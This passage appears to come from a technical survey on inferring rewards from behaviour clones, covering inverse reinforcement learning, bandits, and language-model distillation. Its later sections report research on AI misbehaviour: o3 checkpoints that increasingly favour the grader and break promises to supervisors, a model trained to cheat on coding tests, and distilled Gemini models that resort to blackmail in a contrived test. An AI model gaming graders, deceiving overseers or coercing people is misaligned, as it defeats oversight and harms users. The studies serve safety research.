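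Suppose a second superintendent has Zurcher's first reward but a discount factor of 0.5. He keeps new engines 94 per cent of the time and worn ones 54 per cent, because he cares less about next month. The observer has exact clones of both men, knows their discount factors, and assumes only that they share a reward. Let $d_1$ be how much more Zurcher values a new engine than a worn one in the long run, and $d_2$ the same difference for the second superintendent.

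A replacement leads to a new engine from either state. The difference in reward between replacing a new engine and replacing a worn one is therefore $d_1 + \ln(0.1/0.6)$ according to Zurcher's clone, and the second clone must give the same answer. The clones must also agree on how much better it is to keep a worn engine than to replace it. This gives two equations:

$$d_1 - 1.792 = d_2 - 2.056$$
$$0.9\,d_1 - 0.405 = 0.5\,d_2 + 0.179$$

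The solution is $d_1 = 1.79$ and $d_2 = 2.06$. Both sides of the first equation are then zero, so a replacement costs the same whatever the state of the old engine, which the observer previously had to assume. Keeping a worn engine is still 1.2 better than replacing it. The second reward in the table is no longer possible, because a man with that reward and a discount factor of 0.5 would replace worn engines 95 per cent of the time instead of 46.

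Cao and colleagues prove that two such agents determine the reward up to a constant if their environments differ enough. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a condition that an observer can check by computer. Let $T^i_a$ be the matrix of probabilities that action $a$ leads from each state to each other state in environment $i$. With $k$ actions and $|S|$ states, the condition is

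$$\text{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_k} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_k} \end{pmatrix} = 2|S| - 1$$

Each column corresponds to the unknown value of one state for one agent. The rank can never reach $2|S|$, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change either policy. For the two superintendents, the matrix has four columns and rank 3, so the condition holds. It also held in all 100 random environments that Rolland and colleagues generated, and in a 100-square grid where the two experts differed either in how often they moved in an unintended direction or only in their discount factors.

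The condition fails when the reward includes something the agent can't influence. Imagine a grid coloured like a chessboard, on which every move takes the agent to a square of the other colour. A bonus for standing on white squares would never affect a decision, since the agent alternates between colours whatever it does, and observing experts with more discount factors wouldn't reveal the bonus. (In Rolland and colleagues' grid, an agent that walks into the edge stays where it is, which breaks the alternation.) The same problem arises when the reward depends on the weather or the stock market. Rolland and colleagues prove that if part of the state evolves independently of everything else, including the agent's actions, no number of experts is enough to determine the reward.

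A reward that is only partly determined may still be good enough to train an agent in a new environment. A reward inferred from two environments is provably safe to use in a third exactly when watching an expert in the third would not narrow the choice of reward any further. In a grid with wind, four experts who faced different wind patterns were enough to train an optimal agent for a new pattern, even though the reward remained ambiguous. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, the matrix had rank 552 instead of the 799 required to determine the reward. Once the observer assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of three known features, such as sales and capital, the exact reward could be recovered.

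These results assume exact policies. When the environments are similar, small errors in the policies can cause large errors in the estimated reward. Solving the two superintendents' equations for $d_1$ requires dividing by 0.4, the difference between their discount factors. If the second superintendent's discount factor were 0.89 instead of 0.5, the divisor would be 0.01, and an error of 0.01 in the log-probabilities could shift $d_1$ by about 1.

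### Many clones from one environment

A learner's successive clones usually come from one environment with one discount factor. Whether they narrow the choice depends on how it learns.

For the learner that Jacq and colleagues assume, extra clones don't remove the ambiguity from shaping. Whatever policy the learner currently follows, shaping its reward doesn't change the softmax policy it adopts next. If two such learners started with the same policy but had different rewards from Zurcher's possible ones, they would go through identical policies forever. In the gridworld, 333 exact clones would leave the same 49 numbers undetermined as a single clone of an expert.

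The same is true of a policy-gradient learner that uses full returns over long runs, because shaping changes its expected return only by a constant. If runs stop after a fixed number of steps, shaping also adds a term that depends on the final state, which may distinguish some of the rewards.

The learner that Sivakumar and colleagues assume is different because it responds only to the immediate reward. With a worn engine, it would shift towards keeping under the first reward (1.2 against 0) and towards replacing under the second (1.2 against 9). Two exact clones would therefore be enough to tell which of the two rewards it had. So much of the method's ability to identify the reward comes from assuming a learning rule that few practical algorithms use.

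Clones of one agent can also help if its environment changes. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching an expert adapt as the environment varies and its reward stays fixed. An observer of the gridworld agent could compare a clone from before a wall was added with one from after the agent had adjusted to it.

### When the observer knows less about the learner

Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what an observer can infer without knowing the learner's update rule. Their results cover the no-regret learner, whose average regret approaches zero over time, and the softmax learner, whose estimates converge to the true values. The observer makes a new prediction at every step, and "possible" in the table means that the average prediction error approaches zero over time.

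| What the observer must get right | Vanishing regret | Converging softmax |
|---|---|---|
| The best action | Possible | Open |
| The softmax policy that the true reward implies | Impossible | Open |
| The rewards or action values themselves | Impossible | Possible |

The answers are the same with one state or many, but with many states the last row concerns the long-run values of actions, not their immediate rewards.

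The impossibility proof uses a learner that always picks the first action, as in the earlier example of two worlds. With three actions, this learner has no regret whether the rewards are (1, 0, 0) or (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). The two lists are 0.82 apart, so any prediction of the rewards is off by at least 0.41 on average across the two cases. The observer sees the same behaviour in both, so its total error in one of them must be at least 0.41 times the number of steps.

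This learner is an expert from the first step, so it never learns anything. The proof still shows that vanishing regret is too weak an assumption, because it doesn't force the learner to explore.

The observer can find good actions by copying the learner's latest action. Because the observer is one step late, its regret can exceed the learner's, but by at most 1 if there is one state and by at most the number of states if there are more.

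For the softmax learner, the proof that a single pooled clone is enough splits the clone's error into two parts. One is the random gap between the recorded frequencies and the learner's average policy so far, and the other is the gap between that average and the policy the learner is approaching. With one state and $A$ actions, the error in any reward after $t$ steps is at most

$$\frac{2}{\beta\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2At/\epsilon)}{t}} + \frac{1}{\kappa}\,\frac{F(t)}{t}$$

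with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. Here $\beta$ measures how strongly the learner prefers better actions, $\kappa$ is the smallest action probability in the clone or the final policy, and $F(t)$ is the learner's own total error. The steps don't have to be independent, which is a real advantage over most of the statistical work on drift.

The guarantee becomes useful only after many steps. With three actions, $\beta = 1$, $\kappa = 0.1$, $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $F(t) = \sqrt{t}$, the bound is about 1.2 after 10,000 steps and 0.13 after a million. Most of the bound comes from sampling rather than the learner's early mistakes. If the observer doesn't know the sum of the action values in each state, one number per state also remains undetermined, as with reward shaping.

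Fewer questions are open than the table suggests. With one state, if every predicted reward is within $x$ of the truth, the predicted best action is at most $2x$ worse than the true best action, and the KL divergence between the two softmax policies is at most $2\beta x$. The positive result in the last row therefore implies that the average error also shrinks to zero in the other two rows, at least while $\kappa$ stays away from zero.

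How fast the observer can learn remains open. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that some method keeps the total KL divergence over $T$ steps within a constant multiple of a simple bound. With one state, the bound is $\beta\sqrt{AT}$, and with many states, it is $\beta\sqrt{T}$ times a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions. Neither bound depends on how fast the learner improves, so the conjectures probably need an extra condition. If the learner's estimates improve very slowly, the observer can't be expected to know the rewards better than the learner does.

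### Rewards inferred from exploration

An observer can infer more about the rewards from a learner that explores. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) studies bandit learners whose options stay the same in every round. It defines the inverse bandit problem as estimating the options' average rewards from the learner's choices.

One of the learners Guo and colleagues studied tries all the remaining options in turn. It drops an option when that option's average reward falls behind the best by twice the margin of error, $\sqrt{2\ln T/n}$, where $T$ is the total number of rounds and $n$ is the number of times it has tried each option. If $T$ is 10,000 and the learner drops an option after 300 tries, the margin is 0.25, so the option must be about 0.5 worse than the best. If it drops the option after 1,200 tries, the difference is about 0.25. The observer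 can therefore infer a reward difference from when the learner dropped the option. A single clone of the whole record would keep the number of tries but lose their timing. For UCB, a second standard algorithm that never drops an option completely, they found that the count alone was not enough and that the observer needed the timing of the last switch.

They also prove a limit on any such method. For each inferior option, there are two bandit problems such that every observer's expected error in at least one of them is no less than

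$$\frac{1}{16}\min\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}},\,1\right)$$

where $n$ is the expected number of times the learner tries the option. The reasoning is that the learner's choices can't contain more information about an option than the rewards it received from it. Their two estimators match this limit up to a logarithmic factor.

It is therefore hard to infer rewards by watching a good learner. A typical efficient algorithm tries an inferior option a number of times proportional to $\ln T$, so going from 10,000 rounds to 100 million lowers the limit on the observer's error by only 29 per cent. With two options, the observer's error is inversely proportional to the square root of the learner's regret. Suffix imitation, which discards the exploration, works only because the learner it imitates faces new options in every round.

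Exploration is not sufficient either. A learner could pick options at random for the first $T^{2/3}$ rounds and then commit to the best one. It explores a great deal and its average regret vanishes, but its random choices don't depend on the rewards. The observer therefore learns which option came out best, but not by how much. To infer more, the observer needs a learner whose exploration depends on the rewards it has seen, and needs to know roughly how.

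Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, try to recover the learner's current beliefs instead of the true rewards. They consider learners that choose an option more often when it seems more likely to be the best. In their model, the learner's uncertainty depends only on how often it has tried each option, so an observer can calculate that uncertainty if they know its starting value and the noise in the rewards. The observer can then convert action probabilities into differences between the learner's estimates.

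Suppose a learner chooses between two options with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. In one version of the model, if the learner's uncertainty about each option is 0.2, it believes the first is better by 0.21. If it has the same choice probabilities later, when its uncertainty has halved, it believes the first is better by only 0.10. A softmax formula with $\beta = 1$ would give a difference of 0.85 both times. So two exact clones with identical probabilities can correspond to different beliefs, depending on how much experience the learner has had.

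This inversion becomes unstable as the learner settles on one option. In the same version of the model, an error in a probability of 0.01 has about 15 times the effect of an equal error in a probability of 0.5. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only rounds in which the learner picks an option other than its favourite and both options have a reasonable probability. Such rounds become rare as the learner improves.

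### Choosing from the rewards that remain

An observer may not need to choose among the rewards that fit the behaviour. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) points out that many applications work because all of these rewards serve the purpose equally well. The ambiguity becomes a problem when the rewards disagree, typically in a new environment.

The simplest approach is to take any reward that fits the cloned policies and hope that it transfers. A cautious observer could instead choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss across all the candidate rewards, but this is hard to compute and can lead to timid behaviour. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, prefer to minimise the average loss. Because a policy's return is linear in the reward, this is the same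 as planning with the average candidate reward, which they call the centroid.

The average depends on how the observer weights the candidate rewards. Even a uniform prior over rewards between −1 and 1 favours some policies over others. For example, suppose an agent can stay in one room for ever or move permanently to a second room, where it has two ways to earn rewards. With a discount factor close to 1, moving is better under about two thirds of the possible rewards, because the second room offers two chances of a high one. An observer with this prior would therefore expect the agent to move, even before seeing any of its behaviour.

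Lazzati and Metelli remove this bias by limiting the values of states and actions instead of the rewards, which gives every policy the same weight. The centroids then have simple formulas, and an observer could read their values directly from a clone. For an expert that always acts optimally, the centroid is 1 for each action it takes in the states it visits and 0 for other actions there. For a softmax agent with an entropy bonus, the centroid is the log-probability of each action, up to scale and a constant, because the unknown function $v$ in Cao and colleagues' formula is as likely to be positive as negative and so averages to zero.

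Treating $v$ as constant is simple, but Cao and colleagues note that it amounts to assuming that the agent cares only about the present. The bus example showed that log-probabilities can mislead an observer when the dynamics change. In a test on a grid where the arrow actions were reversed, agents trained on the centroids tended to repeat the expert's actions in the squares it had visited, although those actions now moved them the opposite way. Lazzati and Metelli also acknowledge that weights that are even-handed in the original environment may not be even-handed in a new one.

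Other ways of choosing a reward rely on other assumptions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) allows for imperfect demonstrators and picks the reward under which they outperform a baseline policy by the widest margin. This rules out a constant reward, but the result depends on the observer's choice of baseline.

The prediction of what Zurcher will do after the supplier's change depends on one number. Let $x$ be the shaping value of a new engine minus that of a worn one, where the shaping is added to the first reward. He prefers to keep a worn engine if $x$ is above −1.34 and to replace it if $x$ is below. The assumption that a replacement always costs the same sets $x$ to 0, which predicts that he keeps the engine, and the centroid sets it to −1.79, which predicts that he replaces it. Both rewards fit a perfect clone equally well, so the prediction depends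 on the rule the observer uses to pick a reward.

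## Applying the method to people and to language models

Researchers who test these methods on simulated agents can compare the inferred reward with the true one. They can't do this for a driver or a surgeon, because nobody knows the person's true reward. Developers of a language model know what reward they used in training, but the model may have learned to optimize for something else.

### Drivers, Twitter users and a lake

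*Dealing with Multiple Experts and Non-Stationarity in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Likmeta, Metelli and colleagues, 2021) uses fixed datasets on drivers' high-level decisions on a highway, Twitter users' preferences, and the release of water from Lake Como in Italy. Its algorithms need neither a model of the environment nor further interaction with it.

Ramponi, Likmeta and colleagues' earlier method for experts with several goals was of this kind. It assumes that each cloned expert has stopped improving. The parameter change in LOGEL's equation is then zero, so the reward weights must satisfy

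$$\nabla\psi \, \omega = 0$$

Suppose raising the clone's only parameter would increase the expected count by 0.5 for a blue area and 0.2 for an orange one. If the expert leaves that parameter alone, the two effects on expected reward must cancel, so the blue and orange rewards are in the ratio 2 to −5. The ratio −2 to 5 also fits, because the gradient can be zero at the worst policy as well as the best. The observer has to rule it out another way, for example by assuming that nobody wants a flood.

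One clone per expert is enough if the experts' behaviour has stopped changing. If their goals change over time, the observer needs a clone for each period, as with a learner, but differences between the clones may then reflect new goals instead of learning. For example, a dam operator might start releasing water earlier after a bad flood, either because they now care more about floods or because they have learned how fast the lake rises. Even perfect clones from before and after the flood would fit both explanations.

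Likmeta and colleagues ran experiments in each setting and interpreted the rewards they obtained. Without a true reward for comparison, an observer can judge these rewards only by how plausible they are and how well they predict later decisions. An ordinary cloned policy may predict those decisions just as well, so accurate predictions are weak evidence for any particular reward.

### Changing beliefs about liver transplants

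In *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2022) wanted to know how clinicians' views of what matters in allocating livers have changed over the years. Their aim differs from that of most work on learners. Jacq and colleagues, for example, want the true reward so that they can train a new agent, whereas Hüyük and colleagues also want the sequence of beliefs the clinicians held.

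Hüyük and colleagues treat each allocation as a round of a contextual bandit, with features that describe the patients and the organ. The record doesn't show how the clinician judged the outcomes. They justify the bandit model by noting that newly arriving organs depend very little on earlier allocations. This seems less true of patients, since someone who doesn't get a liver today may be sicker next month.

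In their main model, the reward is a weighted sum of features, and the clinician's belief about the weights is a normal distribution. With a single feature, the belief has a mean $m$ and a variance $v$. After a choice with feature value $x$ and outcome $r$, the belief changes to

$$\frac{1}{v'} = \frac{1}{v} + \frac{x^2}{\sigma^2}, \qquad m' = v'\left(\frac{m}{v} + \frac{r x}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the outcomes. If $m$ is 0 and $v$, $x$ and $\sigma^2$ are all 1, an outcome of 2 moves the mean to 1 and an outcome of −2 moves it to −1. The variance halves either way. To choose, the clinician draws a set of weights at random from the current belief and applies a softmax to the rewards those weights imply.

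The observer knows neither the outcomes nor the initial belief. The algorithm starts with a guess at the true weights and the initial belief, then samples many possible histories of outcomes that would explain the recorded choices. It uses those histories to improve the guess and repeats. A second algorithm does not assume that clinicians update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, only that their behaviour changes smoothly.

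Training one softmax clone per year and reading each feature's importance from its weights would be simpler, but it would confuse confidence with importance, as with Petriconi and colleagues' bandit learners. Suppose a clinician compares two patients who differ by 1 in some feature, draws a weight from their belief about that feature and always picks the patient who looks better under it. If the belief has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1, the clinician favours the patient with the higher value 69 per cent of the time. If experience reduces the variance to 0.25 but leaves the mean, which is the clinician's best guess, unchanged, the figure rises to 84 per cent. The clones' weights for the feature would then rise from 0.81 to 1.67.

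Hüyük and colleagues tested their algorithms on simulated transplant decisions, where they could measure accuracy, and applied them to real ones. They suggest that policymakers could use the method to check guidelines. If a new guideline promotes two features and only one becomes more important in practice, policymakers would know what to revise. However, the main model attributes every change to learning about a fixed set of true weights, so a clinician who follows a new rule without believing in it would appear to have changed their mind.

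### What cloning a language model involves

A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the new state is the old text with that token added. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generalist Reward Models* that ordinary training to predict the next token is behaviour cloning. To clone a language model, an observer therefore collects its outputs and fine-tunes another model to predict them. Developers call this distillation, and they call the target the teacher and the clone the student.

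The probabilities in such a clone can be very accurate. The methods that compare parameters are harder to apply, because developers rarely train language models with plain gradient steps. Optimisers of the Adam family divide each parameter's average recent gradient by the typical size of its recent gradients, so on the first update every parameter moves by about the same amount, whatever the size of its gradient.

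In the earlier example, where the blue area was worth 7 and the orange one −3, LOGEL would estimate the wrong rewards if the learner used Adam. Plain gradient steps with a step size of 0.1 changed the two parameters by 0.29 and −0.05. Adam's first step with the same learning rate would change them by 0.1 and −0.1, and an observer who put those numbers into LOGEL's equations would get rewards of 3.3 and −3.3. Doubling both true rewards would leave the step unchanged, so the observer could no longer infer the size of the reward from the speed of learning. The common variant AdamW also shrinks the weights slightly at every step, regardless of the reward.

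Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model as well. If training reaches the best policy for the reward minus this penalty, the difference in reward between two responses $y$ and $y'$ to the same prompt is

$$R(y) - R(y') = \tau\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y')}{\pi_0(y')}\right)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose training raises the probability of one response from 0.001 to 0.01 and lowers that of another from 0.2 to 0.1. The second is still ten times as common, but the first has the higher reward, by 0.30 if $\tau$ is 0.1. An observer with only a clone of the finished model would rank the two responses the wrong way round, so the observer also needs the original model or a clone of it.

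Comparing weights is no easier, because the clone and the target may have different architectures, and an outsider often doesn't know the target's. An observer could train all the clones from one public model and compare their weights, but the differences would reflect how that public model has to change to imitate the target, rather than the target's own updates.

There are also many more possible states than in a gridworld. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible texts of 20 tokens, so almost every state is unvisited and the clone has to generalise.

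### Rewards inferred from a model's outputs

Researchers have inferred rewards from small language models without training clones of them. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two open research models from the Pythia family, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text. They used a toxicity classifier as the reward and then tried to recover that reward.

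The method compares the tuned model's outputs with those of the original. It adds one trainable layer to the original model to turn the model's internal representation of a text into a score. Training pushes the layer to score the tuned model's texts higher than the original's, with a heavier penalty when the order is wrong.

The inferred rewards classified sentences as toxic or non-toxic with an accuracy of 84.2 per cent for the smaller model and 88.5 per cent for the larger. (The abstract gives a maximum of 85 per cent.) Joselowitz and colleagues also trained the original models again on the inferred rewards and measured how often they produced toxic text:

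| Training | 70M model | 410M model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 12.4% | 23.7% |
| True reward | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| Inferred reward, good run | 6.2% | 22.3% |
| Inferred reward, poor run | 16.5% | 23.6% |

The result for the smaller model is encouraging. Training on the true reward barely changed the larger model, which should have made its reward harder to infer, but the classification accuracy was higher. This suggests that much of the accuracy came from something other than the target's behaviour. In a toy demonstration, Joselowitz and colleagues used only the tuned model's non-toxic outputs and the original model's toxic ones. In the main experiment, the training pool seems to have been 750 toxic and 750 non-toxic sentences from a labelled dataset. Sorting the examples by toxicity beforehand builds into the method's input the fact that the reward concerns toxicity.

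The inferred rewards also classified the sentences slightly better than the true reward did. That would be useful to someone building a toxicity filter, but a faithful copy of the training reward should make the same mistakes.

The ambiguity described in the previous section also appeared here. Joselowitz and colleagues saved a reward function after each of 60 rounds of training. For the smaller model, eight of these classified sentences about equally well but assigned quite different scores, with some mainly punishing toxic text and others mainly rewarding harmless text. They regard this as a strength because it gives the user a choice, but it is a problem for an observer who wants to know what the model is optimising.

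Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, from largely the same group, estimate a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single one. They again analyse the target's own outputs, in models of up to 8 billion parameters. For each prompt, the tuned model and the original each write about 20 tokens, and the method assumes that the tuned model's text has the higher reward:

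$$P(o^+ \succ o^-) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\left(R(o^+) - R(o^-)\right)}}$$

Here $o^+$ is the tuned model's text, $o^-$ is the original model's text, and $R$ is a weighted sum of features from the model's internal representation. The whole text counts as a single action, so there are no later states to account for.

Bou and colleagues split the data into five rounds and used the distribution from each round as the starting point for the next. When they trained a model on the average reward from the first round, it learned to avoid toxic words by drifting off topic, repeating itself and stopping abruptly. Training on rewards from later rounds avoided these problems and reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward. A reward can therefore separate the recorded texts well and still fail when a new model is trained to optimise it.

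Toxicity is easy to detect because a few words are often enough to identify it. On helpfulness, the inferred reward picked the right text 72.5 per cent of the time for a model with 1 billion parameters and 72.9 per cent for one with 8 billion.

The evidence for the method's estimates of its own uncertainty is weaker. Bou and colleagues present the narrowing of the distribution from round to round as progress on identifiability, but a Bayesian method of this type generally becomes more certain as it gets more data, even if its model of the agent is wrong. Bou and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.989 between the uncertainty about a text's reward and the text's distance from the training data. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, uncertainty has to grow as the features become more extreme, so a high correlation is almost inevitable.

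### Rewards read from token probabilities

Li and colleagues use the model's logits, the scores that a softmax turns into token probabilities, instead of its outputs. They treat each logit as the long-run value of its token, which determines the unknown function $v$ in Cao and colleagues' formula and so gives a reward for each token. *Teacher Forcing Recovers Reward Functions for Text Generation* (2022) had derived a reward from next-token training in much the same way.

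In this argument the language model is the clone, and it imitates the people who wrote its training text. The estimated reward would therefore describe what those writers were trying to achieve. An observer who treats it as the model's own aim has to assume that the model is also a softmax-optimal agent.

The shaping terms cancel over a complete response, so ranking two responses to the same prompt by this reward gives the same order as ranking them by probability. As shown earlier, log-probabilities fail as a reward when the environment changes, as when Harold Zurcher's supplier began delivering worn engines. A model that only writes avoids this problem because adding a token to a text always has the same effect, but a model that browses the web or runs code still faces it because the replies it gets can change.

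Li and colleagues prove that if the clone's log-probabilities are within $\varepsilon$ of the writers', its preferences between two responses of $H$ tokens are off by at most

$$\frac{\tau H}{2}\,\varepsilon$$

in total variation distance. With a temperature $\tau$ of 1 and 20 tokens, an error of 0.01 per token gives a bound of 0.1. With 1,000 tokens the same error gives 5, which is no limit at all.

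RM-Bench measures how often a reward model picks the better of two responses. The estimated reward, computed with Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, averaged 70.2 per cent, compared with 70.1 for the best of four purpose-built reward models. It did well on chat (84.7) and safety (91.2) but was close to chance on mathematics (56.7) and code (53.2). These four scores average 71.5, not 70.2, so one of the figures is probably wrong, and a lead of 0.1 points means little in any case. Alibaba had trained the model on preferences between responses as well as on next-token prediction, and the preference training may better explain the safety score.

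The inferred reward depended heavily on the prompt. On academic questions, it agreed with the preferred answer 77 per cent of the time when the instructions were suited to academic work, but only 32 per cent of the time when they were suited to literature and art. Anyone asking what a language model is optimising therefore has to specify the instructions it was following.

Li and colleagues then trained a mathematics model on its own inferred reward, which raised its average score on five benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8. Training on this reward with an entropy bonus would return the original policy, because that policy already maximises the reward plus the bonus. Without the bonus, training makes the model's most probable responses even more probable, and those are often better than responses sampled at random. The higher score therefore isn't evidence that the researchers had found a hidden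 aim.

### Whether a clone takes on its target's aims

An observer may want to query a clone about situations that aren't in the record. The answers are informative only if the clone has learned more than the recorded behaviour, and the evidence from 2025 and 2026 on whether clones do this is mixed.

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that a student model can acquire a trait from data unrelated to it. A teacher model that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. Misaligned behaviour could spread in the same way. In the main examples, the teacher and student are built on the same model, such as GPT-4.1. Nature Asia reports that, in the version published in *Nature* in 2026, the researchers acknowledge that the mechanism is unclear and that the traits were simple.

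The effect seems to be fragile, at least in small open models. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied it under LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small set of added weights while the original weights stay fixed. The trait was transmitted most strongly with an intermediate number of added weights, and it disappeared when they trained the whole model.

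The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. In one test, a student of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of its answers when the system prompt was the same as in training, and in 13 per cent when there was none. The untrained model mentioned them in 9 per cent. Nief and colleagues could not examine the GPT models in which Cloud and colleagues found the effect most reliably, because OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works.

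A student can even acquire a preference that no teacher had. In a preliminary study, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models on uniformly random numbers but left selected numbers out of the loss. This changed the models' favourite animal. An unexpected trait in a clone therefore doesn't prove that the target has it.

More realistic training can pass on serious behaviour. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) investigated why versions of Google's Gemini that had only been through supervised fine-tuning would get confused about the date or, in a contrived test, resort to blackmail. They traced both mainly to the teacher model that wrote the training responses. For some small sets of prompts, having a different teacher write the responses removed the behaviour, but deleting the prompts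 did not.

Further training doesn't necessarily remove what a student inherits from its teacher. In *Imprinting* (2026), a student of a harm-accepting teacher remained less inclined to avoid harm than a student of the ordinary teacher, even after both had the same alignment training. One harm-accepting teacher scored 0.25 for harm avoidance, against 0.51 for the ordinary version, but the two scored almost the same on general knowledge and on HarmBench, a standard safety test, so the difference would have been easy to miss. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) found that these hidden traits can become easier to detect with more training data.

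There is also evidence that some traits don't carry over. The AI company CTGT trained American models on financial reasoning by DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model that was 45 points more censored on China-sensitive questions than on matched controls. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) report that the students got better at finance but were no more censored than before. CTGT has an interest in this result because it builds products of this kind. Still, the result is what we would expect if a clone learns mainly the behaviour in its training data, since financial questions rarely touch on Chinese politics. An observer who used one of these students to study DeepSeek's aims would have missed the censorship.

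A student can also match its teacher's preferences without behaving like it. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own responses and the teacher's probabilities are used to score them, much as Li and colleagues propose for training small models. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes one case in which accuracy rose by 16.2 points and another in which training failed. In the second, the teacher gave higher probabilities to overlong and repetitive responses, so the student learned to produce those instead of learning to reason like the teacher. The teacher's probabilities were a poor measure of quality for text it would not have written.

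These studies all measure habits and stated preferences, not aims in the sense of a reward function. Whether these traits spread depends on the starting model, the training method and the data. An observer who finds a surprising trait in a clone should at least train a second clone on the same prompts but with another model's responses. If the trait appears there too, it probably didn't come from the target.

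### Testing the checkpoints themselves

No published study appears to have inferred the reward of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time, from a set of clones. The closest work follows a frontier model through its training but uses the real checkpoints. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, had access to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. (OpenAI's summary has the title *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*.)

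Højmark and colleagues wanted to know whether the model does what its developers intend or what it believes the grader, the program that scores its outputs, will reward. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, both aims produce the same actions, so no one could tell them apart even with perfect clones. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning one copy of a checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, in which the grader prefers one thing and users or developers prefer the opposite. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.

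The documents have to describe a grader whose preference conflicts with someone else's. In early trials, they described only one party's preference, and the models often inferred that others shared it. A model that changed its style might then have been trying to please the user.

For matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, the measure is the difference in log-odds between the two copies:

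$$\Delta_f = \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2}$$

Here $p_1$ is how often the model uses style $f$ when it believes the grader prefers it, and $p_2$ is how often it does so when it believes the other party prefers it. Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies of each checkpoint to cover three styles and six pairs of parties. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in favour of the grader grew during training. The gaps between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little. However, the evidence that the grader's gap grew was mixed on two of the four main evaluations.

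They also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then found that it couldn't finish the task without it. This is how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The log-odds gap is 0.75 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one. Watching for suspicious behaviour would have revealed less of a difference between them. In separate tests, the two checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent.

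To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party on all four evaluations for the versions trained to please the grader and OpenAI's leadership. The version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of them, which the researchers attribute to incomplete training. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied another version that had learned to cheat on coding tests. For one coding style, its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

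The results for o3 come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Fine-tuning might also change more than the intended beliefs, and a small gap could mean either that the model's behaviour doesn't depend on the grader or that the documents didn't change its beliefs. Researchers have to propose a goal for the model beforehand, and the method tests that one hypothesis rather than producing a reward function.

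The test also requires fine-tuning the checkpoints, which few people outside the developer can do. An outsider could try the same test on clones trained from o3's outputs, but a clone is a different model with its own beliefs about graders. It might have copied o3's pattern of keeping and breaking promises in the transcripts without copying the reason for it.
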